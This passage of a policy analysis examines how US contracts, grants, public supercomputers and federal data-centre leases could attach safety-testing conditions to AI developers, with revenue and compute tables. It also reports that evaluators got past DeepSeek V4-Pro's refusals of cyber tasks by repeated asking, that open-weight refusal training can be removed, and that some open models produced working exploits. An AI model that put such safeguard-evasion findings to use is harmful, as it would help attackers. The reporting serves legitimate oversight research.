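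The government can learn about Chinese models without the developers' agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On offensive cyber tasks, the model was far behind the leading American models but ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. A testing clause would produce this kind of information, but the two institutes could only publish what they found, while an agency with a contract could have refused to pay until Moonshot improved the safeguards.

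Mistral is in a better position to sell to the government, since none of these bans covers French companies. The GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have shut it out of GSA contracts because, as Pullin and colleagues note, the ban on foreign components extended even to open-source data and research. According to Crowell & Moring, the GSA's proposed June revision allowed incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they created no security or foreign-control risk. The revision still favoured American models, but it did not stop a federal buyer from choosing Mistral, and procurement conditions could then bind the company.

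Mistral already has safety duties under European law. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations, including risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers if they offer such models in the EU, whether or not they sell to any government.

### Running a model without its developer

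An agency can copy open weights to its own servers and run the model without sending anything back to the company that trained it. The agency may have to accept a licence, but a licence mainly sets rules for the user. A contractor can do the same and build the model into a product it sells to the agency.

The GSA's September 2025 arrangement with Meta for its free Llama models gave the government little bargaining power. The GSA's role was mainly to check that the models met federal requirements. If it had also asked Meta to test future models for dangerous capabilities, Meta could have refused, and agencies could have gone on using Llama. If Meta had agreed and then broken its promise, the GSA would have had no payment to withhold.

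The arrangement also leaves out Meta's more recent work. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API, so customers send requests to Meta's own servers. A condition limited to Llama would not apply to Muse Spark. If Meta sold Muse Spark to agencies, the company would be in much the same position as OpenAI or Google, with a paid service that the government could stop buying.

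A condition agreed after a developer publishes a model's weights can't recall them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People with the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do that with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because they got past its occasional refusals of cyber tasks by asking a few more times.

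A condition can still work if it applies before a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI and Google both have Pentagon agreements, and both have published open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. A company-wide clause could require each of them to test its next open-weight model before release. Thinking Machines first offered Inkling 2 Small with closed weights on its own platform and planned to publish the weights after external safety testing. No known federal contract required this, so the company could skip the testing next time.

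Owning a copy of an open-weight model gives the government no say over how the developer trains the next one, and the public has the same files. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models are the most governable kind of AI for a state because no supplier can withdraw them or change the policy on their use. That argument is reasonable for the government's own copy, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens it.

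### How far open models trail

The measured gap between open and closed models is only months. If it were years, it would matter much less that procurement conditions miss the developers of open models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. They scored an average of 8 points lower on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

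AISI's July 2026 study covers only cyber capabilities. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from work a technically minded beginner could do to problems for specialists. It also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network by themselves. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks, its performance was closer to that of a model released almost seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

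A newer estimate is slightly less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. AISI also warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

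All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch's general estimate from four months to nearly eight. The article also cautions that testers often run open models through outside providers, and poor service from those providers may make the models look worse than they are.

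Even a model that is half a year behind can do real damage. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

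American companies use Chinese open models, although the public data are patchy and some are now a year old. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. That December, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, published an analysis of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese open models had averaged about 13% of weekly volume over the previous year and had reached close to 30% in some weeks. Slightly under half the traffic comes from the United States, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most companies to try new models, so the figures don't measure American market share. They do suggest that use goes well beyond a few hobbyists.

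### Could conditions spread beyond contractors?

Procurement conditions may influence companies that never sign them. Agencies can impose duties on companies that host or integrate models, or limit which models contractors may use. Developers might also apply a federal standard to all their customers, and their competitors might copy it.

Congress has started to impose duties on companies that host AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*, the security framework required by section 1513 of the defence act is meant to cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. Freshfields expects the new requirements to extend deep into the supply chain and apply to companies of any size. If a cloud company ran Kimi for a Pentagon office, it would have to protect that system even if Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had no federal agreement.

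A host controls access to its own copy of a model, so it can restore some of the safeguards that a developer loses by publishing the weights, such as monitoring for misuse, filtering requests and banning users. A clause that covered all of a host's customers would protect far more people than one limited to federal work, since many companies rent open models from a cloud provider. But it would raise the same legal problems as any condition that extends beyond the purchase, and a criminal could avoid the host by running the model on private machines.

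Hosts and integrators also have little influence over how someone else trains a model. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, told the GSA that most contractors only integrate or use language models. It said they generally cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content, or make the provider disclose a model's intermediate steps. The coalition has an interest in lighter obligations, but its complaint is plausible for a small company that buys access on a large developer's standard terms.

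The GSA's June draft therefore required contractors to use due diligence in selecting and overseeing the developers and operators they relied on, rather than to control them (Venable, 2026). Diligence could spread a safety standard if contractors turned down developers that hadn't tested their models. But contractors would need to know what to look for, and agencies would have to reward them for being selective. If the duties became too burdensome, agencies might buy elsewhere. Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar warned that agencies wanting language models might have to look outside the GSA's contracts if the June draft went ahead (FedScoop, 2026).

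The DeepSeek ban shows that Congress is willing to limit which models contractors use. It could impose a similar limit for safety, allowing contractors to use only models whose developers had run certain tests before release. Thinking Machines and Mistral would then have a commercial reason to run the tests even if neither dealt with the government directly, because contractors are potential customers. This is probably the most promising indirect way to reach developers that want American business.

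The rule would work less well on a Chinese developer that gives its weights away. If a contractor stopped using a free model, the developer would lose some popularity and perhaps some sales of its hosted service, but no licence fee. The rule would also be hard to enforce outside federal work, since downloading a model leaves no invoice for an auditor to find. If the rule accepted tests by anyone, the contractor could test the published model itself and keep using it. The test results would be useful to the agency, but the developer would not have to change anything.

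The cybersecurity record that Schoemaker describes is the best evidence that companies extend a federal standard to all their customers, but there are older examples. In the mid-1980s, when hardly any cars had driver's airbags, the GSA bought about 5,000 Ford Tempos with them. The order helped show that airbags were practical in ordinary cars, but airbags became universal only after Congress required them.

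An AI developer also saves money by keeping one version of a model, and some obligations are hard to meet for only one version. For example, a company that improves security at the laboratory where it trains all its models protects every model there. But a refusal that annoys paying customers is much easier to confine to a government version.

For a standard to spread to companies with no contract, competitors must copy it, or customers, insurers or investors must demand it. Some companies without a federal contract, such as Cohere, G42 and Naver, have published frontier safety policies, but all three had promised to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so procurement doesn't explain those policies. The weak safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that the practices of American contractors have not yet spread to Moonshot.

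### What the missing developers do to reach

Of the 17 developers compared earlier, seven (41%) have Pentagon agreements. If SSI and Thinking Machines both signed, the count would rise to nine (53%). The count at the 44-point capability cut-off would stay at three of seven, because neither start-up is known to reach it. The other four developers at that cut-off are Anthropic and three Chinese companies that publish weights, so signing more American start-ups would do little to raise that count.

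Weighting developers by training compute gives a much more favourable result. The table uses Epoch's estimates for one model from each of seven developers. It omits Google because Epoch lists no estimate for Google's recent models.

| Developer | Model | Training compute, in units of 10^24 operations | Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 500 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 66 | Yes |
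| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | Excluded |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 15 | None found |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | None found |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | 4.4 | None found |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | None found |

Two of these seven developers have Pentagon agreements, and they account for 90% of the compute. The four Chinese companies together account for 5%. None of their listed models comes near SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations (100 in the table's units), so a list based on that threshold would exclude all four.

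The 90% figure is fragile. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the models come from different months. Without xAI, the Pentagon's share of the compute falls to 51%. Compute is also a poor measure of capability here. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which was released six months later and scored slightly higher on Epoch's capabilities index. Weighting by compute therefore greatly understates the importance of the Chinese developers.

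Reach, when measured by capability, also changes over time. A dangerous ability will probably appear first in a closed American model, and every developer known to be at the top has some federal agreement. Suppose the ability appears in January, and a condition makes all the American developers block it. If open models trail by four to eight months, a published model could have the same ability between May and September, with safeguards that users can remove. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The condition could protect the public during those months, but after that the public's protection would depend increasingly on developers that never signed it.

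## What grants and public compute add

A developer with no interest in selling to agencies might still want a research grant, time on a government supercomputer or federal land for a data centre. Any of these could let the government set conditions for the eight developers with no known federal agreement, but none of the eight is publicly known to have taken one. Grants and public computers mostly serve universities and non-profits, and the frontier developers in the government's computing programmes mostly act as suppliers. But OpenAI has agreed to rent a very large data centre campus that is partly on federal land.

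### How conditions enter a grant

Congress authorises an agency to make grants, and OMB sets rules for all agencies in its Uniform Guidance. The agency adds its own standard terms, plus terms for each programme. Applicants first see the programme terms in a notice of funding opportunity, which explains what the money is for, who can apply, how reviewers will score proposals and what recipients may not do. Recipients accept the terms when they accept the award.

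An agency can influence AI work through scoring as well as restrictions. In a grant for laser-based indoor mapping, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely. Laser safety was not a separate scoring criterion, but reviewers gave points for understanding the programme's goals. Bateyko and Levy argue that language like this can work as a condition even when the notice doesn't label it as one. An agency could similarly ask applicants for a plan to test for dangerous capabilities.

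For a grant's terms to cover a problem, the agency has to anticipate it before awarding the money. Some public housing officials used facial recognition with security cameras bought with federal grants to track their tenants. The housing department found that they had broken no rules, because the grant terms did not mention AI. It banned automated surveillance in later grants.

To find out how often agencies plan ahead, Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices that agencies posted on Grants.gov between 2009 and 2024. They searched the notices for terms such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", read the 633 matches and kept the 407 that concerned AI. Of these, 298 offered funding directly for AI work, such as research or training courses, and 109 suggested using AI for some other purpose. Only nine of the 407, or about 2%, set AI-specific restrictions or review criteria.

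The examples cited have little to do with frontier safety. The Library of Congress barred grant recipients from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box" methods in a water pollution programme. The most relevant example is a 2018 Justice Department programme for tools against human trafficking, which required recipients to submit their prototypes for outside audit.

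Nine is probably an undercount, because Bateyko and Levy left out defence and intelligence agencies, and their data contain no notices from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institutes of Health, two of the main funders of research. But OMB's government-wide 2024 risk rules for agencies' own AI expressly exempted grants, and the 2025 rules that replaced them do not cover grants either.

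Most of these grants are also too small to tempt a frontier developer. Average award ceilings for the AI-related programmes ranged from $250,000 to $8 million, except at two agencies, where they were much higher. $8 million is about 0.1% of the $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised.

A more promising approach is to control what grant recipients buy. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. President Trump ordered a revised policy in May 2025, but the method would suit AI. An agency could let recipients spend grant money only on models whose developers had tested them before release, much like the limit on contractors suggested earlier. This might persuade Thinking Machines Lab to test its models, since university researchers were among the first users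 of its Tinker platform. It would not persuade Safe Superintelligence, because the company doesn't sell anything.

### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is the clearest example of a model developer that a grant could bind. In August 2025 Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia to build open models for scientific research. Peddie describes a five-year project in which Ai2 will publish its training data and the complete weights. The project's Nvidia computers have since come online, and Ai2 says others will be able to reuse and extend each training run.

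A condition on this award would apply to training, because that is what the NSF is funding. An agency that buys a chatbot pays for a product the developer has already trained. If the award required Ai2 to test each model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it, the duty would cover every model the project produced. It would also be easier to defend in court than a company-wide clause because it would apply only to the funded programme.

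The NSF would have more trouble with a condition that could stop a release. It is funding the project to give researchers open models, and a model that Ai2 withheld would be no use to them. The NSF and Ai2 could agree in advance on what happens after a failed test, such as releasing the model only to approved researchers. They would have to negotiate an amendment to add this to the present award.

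Ai2 is not a frontier developer by any of the compute tests used so far. Its Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 10^24 operations, or 1% of SB 53's threshold. A grant condition on Ai2 would add a useful safeguard for open models but would not change the count of frontier developers.

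### Who uses public compute

The National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. The NSF began a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. Researchers and teachers at American institutions can apply for time on public supercomputers, credits with cloud companies or access to commercial models. Small companies with a federal grant can also apply. The resources are meant for open research, so a company training a secret commercial model would be a poor fit.

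OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia joined the pilot as contributors. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, offered researchers access to their models. The NSF can set conditions for the researchers who receive these resources, but it has little leverage over the companies that donate them, because they could stop contributing if it demanded safety tests in return.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a larger effort to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, mainly for scientists at the laboratories and approved outside partners. The order calls for cybersecurity standards for outsiders who use the government's data and computers. Those standards are a sensible condition of access, but they don't govern how a company trains models elsewhere.

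In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). They include seven of the 17 developers compared earlier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. All seven have another federal agreement. Meta and the eight developers without a federal agreement are not on the list. Anthropic signed before the President told agencies to stop using its technology, and it is unclear whether its memorandum is still in effect.

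A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties hope to do and commits them to little. The developers also seem mainly interested in supplying the laboratories. FedScoop reports that OpenAI wanted more of the laboratories' researchers to use its frontier models. Smaller signatories may need more from the government. Periodic Labs and Radical AI, for instance, are start-ups that use AI to discover new materials, so access to the laboratories' data and instruments could be valuable to them. A condition on that access might reach such a company before it had a product to sell to agencies, although neither company is on any of the lists of frontier developers.

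### Public machines and private clusters

Private clusters are larger than even large public supercomputers. The table compares three American public machines with xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis, which had about 200,000 accelerators (the chips that do most of the computation in AI training) by mid-2025. Companies have since built bigger clusters, so the ratios understate the current gap.

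| Public machine | Main use | Accelerators | Colossus as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | Nuclear weapons research | 44,544 | 4.5 |
| Aurora, Argonne | Open science | 63,744 | 3.1 |
| Solstice, Argonne (announced October 2025) | Open science | 100,000 planned | 2.0 |

Counting accelerators overstates Aurora's capacity for training language models, because its Intel chips are older and less suited to that work than Colossus's Nvidia chips. More importantly, scientists in many fields share Aurora, while a company can devote an entire private cluster to one training run.

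Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, and each accelerator in Colossus or Aurora performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would take about 15 days on all of Colossus and 45 days on all of Aurora. If the developer won a tenth of Aurora, a generous allocation, the run would take about 15 months, and the model would probably be out of date by the time it finished.

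The gap will be much wider if companies finish the sites they are planning. Aurora drew about 39 megawatts in its benchmark run. The first phase of OpenAI's planned Ohio campus is designed for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. That is about 109 times as much, although the first part will not come online until 2028.

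A large developer therefore does not need the government's computers. A university or small laboratory may well need them, and a condition on public compute could bind it during training. But a developer that depends on a shared public machine is, almost by definition, not training the largest models.

### The January 2025 order on federal land

Large developers do need land and electricity, and the government has plenty of sites with power lines and room to build. President Biden tried to attach safety conditions to the use of those sites through Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them to companies for "frontier AI data centers", defined as data centres that could develop a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art.

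According to Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), applicants had to describe the training they planned to do and the security measures they proposed. The departments were then to write several duties into the leases, as far as their legal powers allowed:

- **Security:** Companies would follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including standards for protecting model weights.
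- **Evaluation:** Owners and operators would sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, the body now known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that it could help assess the models' risks.
- **Investors:** Companies would report who was financing the site and the models that ran there, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- **National security:** Companies would take part in recurring assessments of models developed at the site and offer agencies access to those models.

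These duties would have covered more of a developer's work than any procurement condition now in force. The security and evaluation terms applied to models that anyone developed, modified or stored at the site, whether or not an agency bought them. None of the testing clauses considered earlier covered the model that Northgate, the hypothetical developer with five models, kept for its own researchers. The evaluation term would cover all five models if Northgate trained them on federal land, but might cover only one if Northgate trained them elsewhere and ran just that one at the site.

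The order called for a memorandum to "facilitate" evaluations, but it did not require a model to pass them, and nothing in its terms would have delayed a release. It also placed the evaluation duty on the companies that owned or operated the data centre, while letting them bring in other companies to do the work there. A developer that rented capacity from an operator might therefore have owed the government nothing directly. In that case, the operator would have needed to pass the duty on through its own contract with the developer, much as a contractor passes on the GSA's terms.

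The departments never tested these terms, because President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the Energy Department asked for proposals for its sites. The replacement, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), keeps the offer of federal land but contains no duty to secure weights or submit models for evaluation. It mainly aims to speed up permits, but it also promises large data centres financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A future president could attach safety conditions to that support, though a developer that can raise the money privately might decline it.

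### The leases since July 2025

The Energy Department asked companies for proposals at four sites in the autumn of 2025 and has leased land at a fifth, the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Idaho terms were typical of its approach. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, report that projects had to be viable without direct government funding. Applicants could discuss supplying the department with computing power but did not have to. At Paducah, Kentucky, the selection criteria were technological readiness, finances and permitting plans, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*.

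| Site | Company chosen | Planned size | AI developer named | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | OpenAI | Broke ground in March |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | None | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | None | Chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | – | – | No longer taking proposals in August |
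| Idaho National Laboratory | None found | – | – | Unclear |

None of the three chosen companies is a frontier developer. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank, builds energy projects and data centres. Brookfield is an investment firm, and Amentum is an engineering contractor. Federal land has produced the same problem as sales through a cloud company, because the business that signs with the government is not the one that trains the model.

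At Portsmouth, SB Energy leases federal land and has agreed to help pay for the environmental cleanup, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). OpenAI then signed its own 20-year lease with SB Energy in August 2026. The campus is only partly on federal land, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Even if the government's lease contained a condition on training, OpenAI might be able to do the training in a building on the private land.

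No known term at any of these sites requires an AI developer to secure its weights or have its models evaluated. The department could have negotiated such terms without announcing them. NNSA, which manages the Savannah River project, says any lease there must still pass safety and security evaluations (NNSA 2026), but these are evaluations of the project and don't necessarily cover the models. Officials who wanted the duties in Biden's order could still ask for them at Savannah River because the parties have not agreed on a final lease. At Portsmouth, they would probably have to offer something in return.

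Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, describes the Portsmouth campus as the first that OpenAI has leased directly. OpenAI already has Pentagon agreements, so a condition tied to the site would not add a developer to the count, but it could cover work that those agreements may not if the company trains its leading models there. The condition would also be hard to escape once the campus is built, because OpenAI could not move several gigawatts of equipment as easily as it could stop selling a chatbot to the government.

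### Public compute abroad

Other governments also lend developers computing power, and American conditions don't apply to it. Mistral, one of the eight developers with no known federal agreement, used Leonardo, a European Union supercomputer in Italy, to help develop its first model in 2023. Swiss universities trained Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, on the public Alps supercomputer. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is more than Epoch's estimate for the Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model in the earlier compute table, though Apertus is much less capable than any of them.

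European governments could require safety testing as a condition of using these machines, which would let them bind developers that the US government can't. But they would face the same difficulty once a developer grew. Mistral, for example, has since turned to commercial clusters and is building its own data centre near Paris.

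## What a developer would lose by dropping its contracts

A developer can usually stop selling to the government when its agreement runs out, so a safety condition lasts only as long as the developer prefers complying to leaving. Most developers would lose very little money by leaving. The risk of government action against a company that leaves probably matters more, but it is much harder to estimate.

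### When staying pays

A developer that considers only its own interests will stay if:

**M + A + H > C**

- **M** is the yearly margin on federal sales, meaning the revenue minus whatever the developer would save by no longer serving agencies.
- **A** is the value of access and reputation, such as classified work and private customers who trust a federal supplier.
- **H** is the harm the developer avoids by not leaving, such as a blacklisting or a hostile decision on exports.
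- **C** is the yearly cost of complying, counted across every product the condition covers.

The terms on the left depend mostly on the developer's relationship with the government, while C depends on the scope of the condition. If a clause covers only the model an agency buys, C can't be much larger than the federal business, because the developer's other sales are unaffected. A clause that covers every model in the corporate group can affect all of the developer's sales without increasing M.

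A can be negative if customers or staff dislike the government work. C can be close to zero if the developer would have taken the precaution anyway.

### Federal revenue as a share of sales

Each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at roughly $14 billion in February 2026, so the award was worth at most about 0.7% of its annualised sales. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, Sam Altman expected OpenAI to finish 2025 with $20 billion in annualised revenue, which would make its award worth at most 0.5% of that revenue.

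The $20 billion figure is OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, so the company earned less than that during the year. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, based on accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. With that figure, the share rises to about 0.8%.

Both companies have since grown so quickly that the same ceiling now looks much smaller.

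| Developer and date | Annual revenue or run rate | $100 million as a share | Status of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1.0% | Reported by the company |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.5% | Company forecast |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $70 billion | 0.14% | Unconfirmed |
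| Anthropic, October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% | Company filing |

Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the June 2025 figure for OpenAI. The latest Anthropic figure is from the company's November share-sale filing, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. For OpenAI in September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources for recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, while Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that the company told investors roughly $50 billion. The lower figure is easier to believe because OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. An annual rate of $70 billion would mean about $5.8 billion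 in September alone, leaving July and August slightly below the second quarter's monthly average. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

The ceilings overstate what developers earn from these awards. By March 2026, the Pentagon had obligated about $2 million to OpenAI, or about 0.01% of a $20 billion run rate.

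But the awards also leave out other federal sales, such as those through the GSA or a cloud company. Anthropic's prospectus gives a better overall measure. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If annual revenue means the October run rate, the limit is $810 million a year, about eight times the Pentagon ceiling. If it means 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion, the limit is only $46 million.

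xAI is in a different position because it belongs to SpaceX. Federal agencies accounted for about 20% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*, and Jacobs, in *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO with rockets, AI, and Mars ambitions*, gives the total as $18.7 billion. That makes roughly $3.7 billion in federal sales, mostly for things other than Grok. SpaceX could drop Grok's agreements and keep launching satellites, unless officials decided to punish the whole company. It does have other large customers. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or $15 billion a year.

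Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell agencies far more than AI models. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose all three, along with Oracle, to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Like SpaceX, they could lose more than the value of their AI agreements, but only if they also lost other federal work over a dispute about a model.

### Benefits missing from the revenue figures

Sales to other government contractors are the best documented of these benefits. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company's executives told a court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They also expected to lose more than $150 million in recurring revenue immediately, whereas the 2025 award could have paid $100 million a year.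 The company made these predictions while seeking a court order, and they describe the effects of being expelled. A developer that let its contract expire quietly might keep most of its contractor customers.

A developer would also lose access to classified work, though there is no good way to put a dollar value on that access. A company needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility security clearance, and the government can withdraw the clearance once no classified work requires it. A developer that left would therefore need a new sponsor before it could return. Classified work may plausibly also teach a developer things it can use in commercial products, but secrecy rules limit this, and nobody outside the government can measure it.

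A developer that drops its contracts may have less say over federal standards. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* argues that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems, so a developer has reason to help negotiate them. But developers can also be heard in other ways, as Anthropic's part in the White House accord shows.

An export restriction could cost a developer much more than losing any of the known contracts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reports that the company disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, and that the department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter, so stopping all its sales for one day would have cost more than the Pentagon ceiling for a year.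 Its other models stayed available, however, and the actual loss was presumably smaller. In Fortune (2026), cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research because other developers would fear losing billions to a similar order.

The restrictions show how much the government can harm a developer, but it is unclear whether keeping a contract would prevent that harm. Nobody has shown that Anthropic would have avoided the restrictions by staying on good terms with the Pentagon. A developer that leaves a contract also remains subject to export law.

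Officials might favour a defence supplier when they lease federal land or approve a power line, but this is even more speculative. The published criteria for the Paducah data centre site did not include whether an applicant sold models to the Pentagon.

Dropping contracts can help a developer's reputation. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in early 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% from one day to the next and Claude downloads rose 51% over the same weekend, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower reported in Quartz. The jump in uninstalls was brief and is weak evidence of any lasting effect on revenue. More importantly, Anthropic had refused to remove limits on surveillance and weapons, and a developer that left to avoid having its models tested for bioweapons risk would probably get much less sympathy from consumers.

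Investors did not require good relations with the Pentagon. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, while the designation was still in force, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### The price of two conditions

Suppose that Northgate, the hypothetical developer with five models, has sales like Anthropic's. Its federal agreement pays the full $100 million a year. An agency proposes one of two company-wide conditions: Northgate must either share the results of safety tests it has already run, or delay its flagship model by three months for further testing. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

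- Northgate keeps 50% of any extra revenue as margin.
- Sharing results takes four employees one month for each of the four models Northgate releases or sells, at $50,000 per employee per month. Secure storage and legal advice add $200,000 a year.
- Sales grow by $5.4 billion from one quarter to the next, and a quarter of that growth depends on the new flagship.
- The delay happens once a year, and sales catch up fully afterwards.

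The growth figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. The other numbers are invented.

Sharing the tests costs $1 million a year (4 × 4 × $50,000, plus $200,000). The federal margin is $50 million, so Northgate stays. If the agency spent only $2 million a year, close to what the Pentagon had obligated to OpenAI by March, the margin would be $1 million and Northgate would break even. Even a low-cost condition can therefore be too expensive for a developer if the agency spends little of the contract's stated value.

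The three-month delay costs Northgate a quarter of $5.4 billion in sales, or $1.35 billion. At a 50% margin, it loses $675 million in profit, more than 13 times what it earns from the government. That ratio doesn't depend on the margin, because the same margin applies to commercial and government sales. Northgate will leave unless A and H together are worth at least $625 million a year.

The delay costs about $52 million a week if the total is spread evenly over 13 weeks. The table shows how long a delay could last before Northgate would do better to leave.

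| What Northgate would lose by leaving | Value per year | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million in federal sales | $1 million | About 3 hours |
| $100 million in federal sales | $50 million | About 1 week |
| The same, plus $250 million in access, reputation and avoided harm | $300 million | About 6 weeks |
| The same, plus $625 million in access, reputation and avoided harm | $675 million | 3 months |

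The estimate is sensitive to the share of growth that depends on the flagship. If that share is 10% instead of 25%, the federal margin would cover the losses from about two and a half weeks of delay. If all the growth depends on the flagship, it would cover less than two days.

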